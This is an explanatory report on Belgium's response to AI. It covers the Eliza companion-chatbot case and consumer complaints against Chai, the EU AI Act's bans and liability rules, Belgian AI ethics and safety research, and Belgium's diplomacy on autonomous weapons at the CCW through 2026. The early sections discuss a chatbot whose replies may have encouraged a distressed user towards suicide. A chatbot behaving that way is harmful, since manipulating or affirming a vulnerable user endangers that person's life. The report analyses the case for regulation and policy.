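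SAICC filed *Klacht met betrekking tot de chatbots aangeboden door Chai Research Corp* (2023) with FPS Economy on 3 June, citing the general duty in Belgian law to sell only safe products and services. It argued that Chai had probably never done a proper risk assessment, that children could get past the nominal minimum age of 17, and that selling software as a "friend" misled consumers. SAICC asked the ministry to open an investigation and to consider what measures the economy minister could take. The complaint states as fact that the chatbot contributed to a suicide, which goes further than the evidence. Its legal argument doesn't depend on that claim, though, because a product can be unsafe even if nobody can prove that it caused a particular death.

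Neither authority appears to have published a decision. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority had already ordered the maker of another companion app, Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. So the GDPR can be used against such apps, though Dewitte complained that the first Italian order had changed little about how Replika worked.

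The economy committee of the Chamber of Representatives held a hearing on AI in September 2023 (Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Les aspects éthiques et sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023)). ChatGPT had already made AI a topical subject everywhere by then, so the hearing is weak evidence that the suicide prompted parliament to act.

### Did the case shape the AI Act?

There is little evidence that Eliza changed the Act. De Ketelaere had asked for companion chatbots to be listed as high-risk, and would also have accepted an outright ban, but the final text does not list them as high-risk. A chatbot sold as a treatment could be high-risk as a medical device, but Chai sold its chatbots as friends.

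The disclosure duty has applied to companion chatbots since August 2026. It would probably not have helped Pierre, who had told his wife that Eliza was a chatbot.

The rules for general-purpose models would probably have missed GPT-J too. The Commission's guidelines use a rough threshold of 10²³ computing operations in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that the model trains on. The complaint gives 402 billion tokens for GPT-J:

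6 × 6 billion × 402 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10²²

That is about a seventh of the threshold. Today's companion apps can use much larger models, but the duties then fall mainly on the model's developer. A company that adapts a model takes on duties only if the adaptation is very substantial, normally using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Dewitte had pointed out this gap in 2023, when Parliament proposed duties for the makers of foundation models but not for companies that fine-tune them into companions.

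The ban on manipulation comes closest to what the open letter called for. The Commission's 2021 draft covered "subliminal" techniques and the exploitation of some vulnerable groups. The final version adds purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, including harm that builds up over time. A regulator would therefore not have to prove that Eliza caused Pierre's death, but it would have to show that the replies were a manipulative technique and not just agreement with the user. Chai could answer that it never designed the app to push anyone towards suicide.

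Parliament adopted its wider version of this ban in June 2023, less than three months after the case, so the case may have influenced it. But members had been proposing amendments to the Act since 2022, and no known negotiating document links the new wording to Eliza. Michel later chaired the ministers who adopted the Act in 2024, but the ban was settled by then. The case probably gave campaigners a strong example for a change already under discussion.

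The ban has applied since February 2025, but Belgium has no authority to enforce it or the other bans. In the meantime, the Data Protection Authority published a 15-page brochure in April 2026 on the public's privacy rights when using chatbots and other AI. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, describes it as the first in a new series. The brochure is useful for someone who wants to know what happens to their messages, but it puts no new obligation on a company like Chai.

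A change in liability law could matter more to a family like Pierre's. Under a new EU directive, people can claim compensation for defective software as they can for a defective appliance, including for death and medically recognised psychological harm. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes it too hard for a family to prove that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume that it did once the family has shown that this is likely. This presumption would have eased the main difficulty in the Eliza case, although the family would still have had to sue a small company in California.

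### Who works on AI ethics and safety

The people who responded to the Eliza case came mostly from law and ethics, the fields where Belgium's research community is most visible. Smuha had coordinated the EU expert group that wrote the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in 2019, and SAICC's consumer complaint relied on those guidelines four years later. SAICC has only four people on its team page. It published both complaints in full, along with a record of the data traffic from the Chai app, so that people in other countries could copy the method.

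Smuha also started a summer school in Leuven on the law, ethics and policy of AI, which has run every year since 2021. Demand far exceeded the number of places, so the teaching material became an open-access book. In 2025 the Hamburg law faculty's Juraboard advertised the school's fifth-anniversary edition.

The Knowledge Centre Data and Society does more practical work, turning law and ethics into guides and tools for companies and public bodies. It has no power to check whether they comply with the law. The centre brings together research groups from KU Leuven, Ghent University and the VUB in Brussels, with money from the Flemish AI plan.

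Poullet founded a research centre on computing and law in Namur in 1979, long before most universities had one. The Royal Flemish Academy, which takes a broader view of AI in society, asked Helga Nowotny, a sociologist of science, to lead a year of discussions with Belgian researchers. These led to *AI als aanjager van verandering* ("AI as a driver of change"), a report by Nowotny, Van Hoyweghen and Vandewalle (2023).

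Technical safety research is harder to identify because it is done in ordinary computer science departments. Belgium has no prominent laboratory devoted to keeping the most advanced models under control. Wallonia's ARIAC project includes some safety research, but its subject, trustworthy AI, is much broader.

One clear result comes from Luc De Raedt's group at KU Leuven, which won a distinguished paper award at the international AI conference IJCAI in 2023 for a method that makes a learning program avoid dangerous actions. The researchers write down safety rules in a form of logic that can handle uncertainty, and use them to work out how likely each action is to be safe. The method then multiplies the program's own preference for an action by that probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

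new probability of an action = (old probability × chance that it is safe) / sum of the same product over all actions

Say a driving program would accelerate with probability 0.6 and brake with probability 0.4, and the chances of staying safe are 0.2 and 0.9 respectively. The products are 0.12 and 0.36, so after rescaling the program accelerates with probability 0.25 and brakes with probability 0.75. The program can keep learning while the rules steer it, because they change the probabilities gradually instead of vetoing actions. The tests used simple games and a simulated racing car. The method also requires someone to write down what counts as dangerous, which is much easier for a car near the edge of a track than for a conversation like Pierre's.

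Brussels also has many organisations that work on AI because the EU institutions are there. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, has argued that most consumer AI falls outside the Act's high-risk categories and that the EU needs stronger rules against manipulative design. This argument is directly relevant to companion chatbots. But the centre addresses EU lawmakers, and its presence in Brussels is not a good indication of the size of the Belgian research community.

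There is little evidence of a Belgian chapter of PauseAI, an international campaign to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, and no record of the chapter's membership or results. PauseAI (2023) called a protest outside Microsoft's innovation centre in Brussels in May 2023, and the campaign announced another at the European Parliament for February 2026. Both were aimed mainly at the EU.

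## What has Belgium done about autonomous weapons?

The AI Act does not cover purely military systems, so Belgium has dealt with AI in weapons in its own parliament and at the United Nations in Geneva. Autonomous weapons, which campaigners call killer robots, select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Belgium does not appear to have a law against them, despite some headlines in 2018 suggesting otherwise. Its diplomats have become bolder over the years, and in October 2026 they proposed talks that would produce a draft treaty within a year.

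### Old bans and a new resolution

Belgium was the first country to ban antipersonnel landmines, in 1995, and the first to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, in 2006. International treaties followed in 1997 and 2008. Human Rights Watch says Belgium played a leading role in the landmine treaty and actively supported the cluster munitions treaty. The Dutch peace organisation PAX, which dates the landmine ban to 1996, believes the Belgian laws were crucial in both negotiations. The laws at least showed other governments that a NATO member could give up these weapons.

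In 2015 Steven Vandeput, the defence minister, said the prospect of autonomous weapons gave him "cold shivers". In December 2017, 116 Belgian roboticists, AI experts and other scientists called on the government to support a treaty on such weapons, and the campaign group PAX spoke at a hearing in the federal parliament. On 30 May 2018, Human Rights Watch criticised Belgium for not having called for treaty negotiations. It expected parliament to vote on a motion that day.

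The defence committee of the Chamber of Representatives adopted the resolution on 4 July, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe*. The resolution asks the government to support international efforts to prohibit the use of fully autonomous weapons and to ensure that the Belgian army never uses them. The full Chamber still had to vote, though Hendrik Bogaert, a Flemish Christian Democrat MP, said that "the political decision has been made". PAX reported that parliament had passed the resolution unanimously but gave no date, so it may have meant the committee vote.

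PAX also wrote that parliament had "voted to ban killer robots", which is wrong whichever vote it meant. MPs use a resolution to tell the government what they want. It creates no offence, and courts cannot apply it. A government that ignores it risks only awkward questions. Stop Killer Robots made a related mistake when it wrote that the resolution still had to be turned into law, because resolutions do not become laws. The landmine and cluster munition bans could serve as models abroad because they were statutes.

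### The attempt at a real ban

MPs later considered a proposal to go further by adding autonomous weapons to Belgium's law on prohibited weapons. On 10 November, almost certainly in 2021, the defence committee held a hearing on it and on a proposal for Belgium to take the lead in negotiating a treaty. The defence ministry, the Belgian Red Cross, PAX and the British organisation Article 36 all spoke. In *Leadership at the Belgian parliament on regulating autonomous weapons*, Article 36's adviser Minor set out how such a ban could work.

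Minor defined an autonomous weapon broadly, as any system that matches sensor data to a "target profile" and applies force without a person deciding exactly where, when or against what. This definition covers weapons already in use, including fast defensive systems such as the Goalkeeper gun on Belgium's frigates, which can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. She proposed banning systems that target people and systems that their users cannot meaningfully control, and placing limits on the rest, such as how large an area they may cover and for how long. The Belgian proposal dealt only with the lack of human control, so she urged MPs to add a ban on systems that target people.

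The weapons law does not appear to have changed since, and it is unclear what became of the proposal on treaty talks. The defence ministry's position is also hard to establish. Vandeput's shivers were a personal reaction and did not commit the army to anything. Belgium's proposals in Geneva represent the position of the whole government, including the defence ministry, but they do not specify which systems the army would refuse to buy.

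### A forum where one country can say no

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The convention provides a general framework, and each of its five protocols sets rules for one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. A treaty on autonomous weapons could become a sixth protocol.

Members decide by consensus, so in practice a single country can block a decision. This gives the major military powers a reason to take part, since nobody can outvote them. It also lets them stop any rule they dislike.

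Informal talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the talks. The group is open to every member state and prepares recommendations. The members then decide at their annual meetings or at a review conference, held every five years.

In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. They confirm that international humanitarian law, which protects people in war, applies to these weapons, and that responsibility stays with humans. Belgium proposed the principle on interaction between humans and machines. The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Belgium to chair group of experts on the normative framework* claims a leading role for the country and calls this principle the "keystone" of future rules. That claim is generous, because the principle establishes that some human involvement is necessary to comply with the law, but not how much or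 at what point, and countries have been arguing about that ever since.

By 2020 Belgium was working with countries that wanted more. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) lists it in a joint submission with Austria, Brazil, Chile, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand. All but Germany and Belgium made another joint submission in 2021. Germany had teamed up with France, and Belgium was by then chairing the group and had to look neutral.

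### Pecsteen's year in the chair

Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, a Belgian ambassador, chaired the group in 2021. Its mandate was running out and a review conference was due in December, so he had one year to turn the guiding principles into recommendations. After an online exchange in the summer, the group met in Geneva from 3 to 13 August, from 24 September to 1 October and from 2 to 8 December (Reaching Critical Will, *2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*). It met for 20 days in total, more than in any previous year.

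Halfway through the August session, Pecsteen circulated a paper with draft recommendations. It covered the law of war, human responsibility, human involvement, and the legal reviews that countries carry out before adopting a weapon. Its main idea, taken from France and Germany, was to separate fully autonomous weapons, which countries would reject, from partially autonomous ones, which they would regulate. Bruun reports in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* that several delegations doubted whether anyone could separate the weapons by degree of autonomy.

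Article 36 had a more basic objection, to the paper's definition of fully autonomous weapons as systems designed to operate outside any framework of human command and control. In *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis*, Moyes (2021) argued that no army would build such a system. Switching a weapon on is already a form of control, so the ban would cover almost nothing. Moyes also criticised the paper for not clearly calling for legal rules and for leaving out a ban on systems that target people.

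Suppose an army launches a drone that circles over 50 square kilometres for six hours and dives at any vehicle its software recognises as a tank. The drone would not be fully autonomous under the chair's definition, because a commander launched it. Moyes would ask whether the commander understands how the software recognises tanks, whether it does so reliably, and whether the area and time are limited enough to predict what the drone will hit. If it could also attack people, Article 36 would prohibit it outright.

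Moyes still considered Pecsteen's paper a very positive move, because it got delegations talking about combining prohibitions with regulations. This "two-tier" approach gained support during the year. Most delegations moved away from the weakest part of the paper, its use of levels of autonomy, and came to prefer rules based on how a weapon is used.

Countries disagreed much more about whether the rules should be binding. A large group wanted a treaty, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines and the African Union's members, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) joined them in 2021. They argued that deciding whether an attack is lawful takes human judgement, which an army cannot hand over to a machine. France and Germany favoured a political declaration. The United States promoted a voluntary code of conduct and argued that autonomous weapons could be more accurate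 and so protect civilians better. Russia considered existing law sufficient. Bruun counts China among the treaty's supporters, but Human Rights Watch found no clear Chinese position on whether existing law was enough.

Pecsteen proposed a two-step compromise. The December review conference would adopt a political declaration based on his paper, then give the group a new mandate to work towards an "instrument" regulating these weapons. He asked delegations to accept some "constructive ambiguity". India, Turkey and the United States found the draft declaration too far-reaching, while Austria, Ireland and several Latin American countries wanted something stronger. Some delegations, including the American one, disliked the word "instrument" because it sounded like a treaty. Russia wanted to renew the old mandate unchanged.

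The group agreed on only a few paragraphs, one of which recorded that it had reached no consensus. Pecsteen published the rest as a non-binding chair's summary. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, one possible point of agreement in the summary was that commanders or operators must exercise judgement over how a weapon is used, including by limiting what it can do. The summary also set out four options: a treaty, a political declaration, a non-binding guide to existing law and good practice, or no new measures.

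Countries salvaged a mandate through informal talks in time for the review conference. The group was to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and had ten days to do so in 2022, though most delegations had wanted 15 or 20. Belgium and 15 other countries, including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, complained in a joint statement, saying that countries should use a veto "responsibly and seldom".

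Pecsteen controlled the drafts and the timetable, and he or another chair could have circulated the paper earlier and with a better definition. That would have pleased the treaty's supporters but would not have won over Russia, and the United States and India already thought the softer text went too far. When Belgium chaired the EU Council in 2024, it could have passed the AI Act over the objections of a few governments, but in Geneva a single government could block Pecsteen's text.

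His Dutch successor as chair, Robert in den Bosch, had more time, with 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. He worked throughout on a single "rolling text", which delegations revised from session to session. The group reached consensus, but only after removing many of the stronger provisions.

### From sponsor to treaty advocate

After Pecsteen's term ended, Belgium could take sides again. In a working paper published by the United Nations (2022), it and 22 other delegations asked the group to recognise the central place of humans in the use of force. Belgium co-sponsored draft resolutions on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly in 2024 and, as the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) shows, again in October 2025. The Assembly decides by majority vote, so no state can veto its resolutions, but they are not binding.

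In November 2025 Belgium was one of five countries that submitted a paper on behalf of 42 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (United Nations, 2025). The 42 said that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations and that they were ready to start. France and Germany, which had preferred a political declaration four years earlier, also signed.

The group adopted its final text, a "set of elements" for an instrument, on 4 September 2026. Delegations reviewed it the following week, in a debate recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons for the first time. They had also agreed that complying with the law requires control and human judgement, and had settled on some measures to reduce risks. But the text no longer required weapons to be reliable, predictable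 and traceable, or called for a new legal review after a weapon is modified. The ICRC said the text mostly restated general principles and gave little practical guidance to people who develop or use these weapons.

Belgium also looked for a way forward that others could accept. With France, Germany and Singapore, it wrote a paper on options for the next step, and it organised a side event to discuss them. The options ranged from continuing the existing talks, which Brazil called unacceptable, to using Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of members can call a negotiating conference. Singapore warned that a treaty would hardly be effective if the countries most able to build these weapons stayed out.

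Belgium's older precedents are relevant to that objection. Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2021 that the United States, which never joined the cluster munitions treaty, had used the weapons only once since the treaty was adopted. That suggests a treaty can influence countries outside it, but not reliably, since the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. Autonomous weapons may also be harder to stigmatise than cluster bombs, which are easy to recognise, because a drone may look the same whether a person or its software chooses the target.

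### The November 2026 conference

Belgium went further than before in October 2026, when it proposed with Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama that the group negotiate a new protocol over 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft by the end of that year, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. The seven proposed to build on the September elements and did not list specific prohibitions. Løvold's newsletter openly favours a treaty, which is more likely to affect its judgements than its list of sponsors.

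Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee at the review conference, then proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A clear majority backed his timetable when the conference opened on 16 November. About a dozen countries supported the one-year deadline Belgium had asked for.

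The text became weaker over the final days. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the changes, most of which delegates made in private.

| Stage | What countries would do |
|---|---|
| Seven-country proposal, October | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft due in 2027 |
| Schialer's proposal, 23 October | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft due by 2028 |
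| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, around 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly refused to accept "negotiate" or any mention of prohibitions. Replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" may matter less than it seems, because the UN has used "elaborate" for drafting treaties, including its convention on cybercrime. The larger concessions were dropping the word "protocol", which would have meant binding rules, and keeping the requirement of consensus. Any one country can therefore stop the instrument from becoming binding or block its adoption.

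Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) emphasised the new work and its target date, while Løvold called the result a failure to launch negotiations, which is closer to how the treaty's supporters saw it. Nearly 100 countries had backed talks on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Still, the United States accepted a mandate in 2026 to write an "instrument", a word it had objected to in 2021 even as a goal for future talks.

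### How far Belgium has moved

In 2018 Belgium had not called for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but by late 2026 it was among the countries asking for one soonest. This change brought the government into line with the part of the resolution about international efforts, though other events may explain it better. Germany and France also moved towards negotiations, and armies began using weapons with more autonomy in Ukraine. Belgium was still willing to look for a compromise only weeks before it joined the more ambitious proposal, as its options paper with Singapore shows.

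If the consensus talks stall, Belgium will have to decide whether to keep working within them. Stop Killer Robots (2026) favours negotiations under Article 8 of the CCW if necessary, which at least 65 members would have to back. The campaign counts 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty, so there may be enough support, even though some of the 130 must be outside the CCW. But an Article 8 conference has to adopt a protocol in the same way as the original convention was adopted, and opponents could argue that this also requires consensus.

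The other possibility is to negotiate outside the CCW, as countries did for landmines and cluster munitions. Belgium helped bring about both treaties, but Russia, India and the United States have joined neither.
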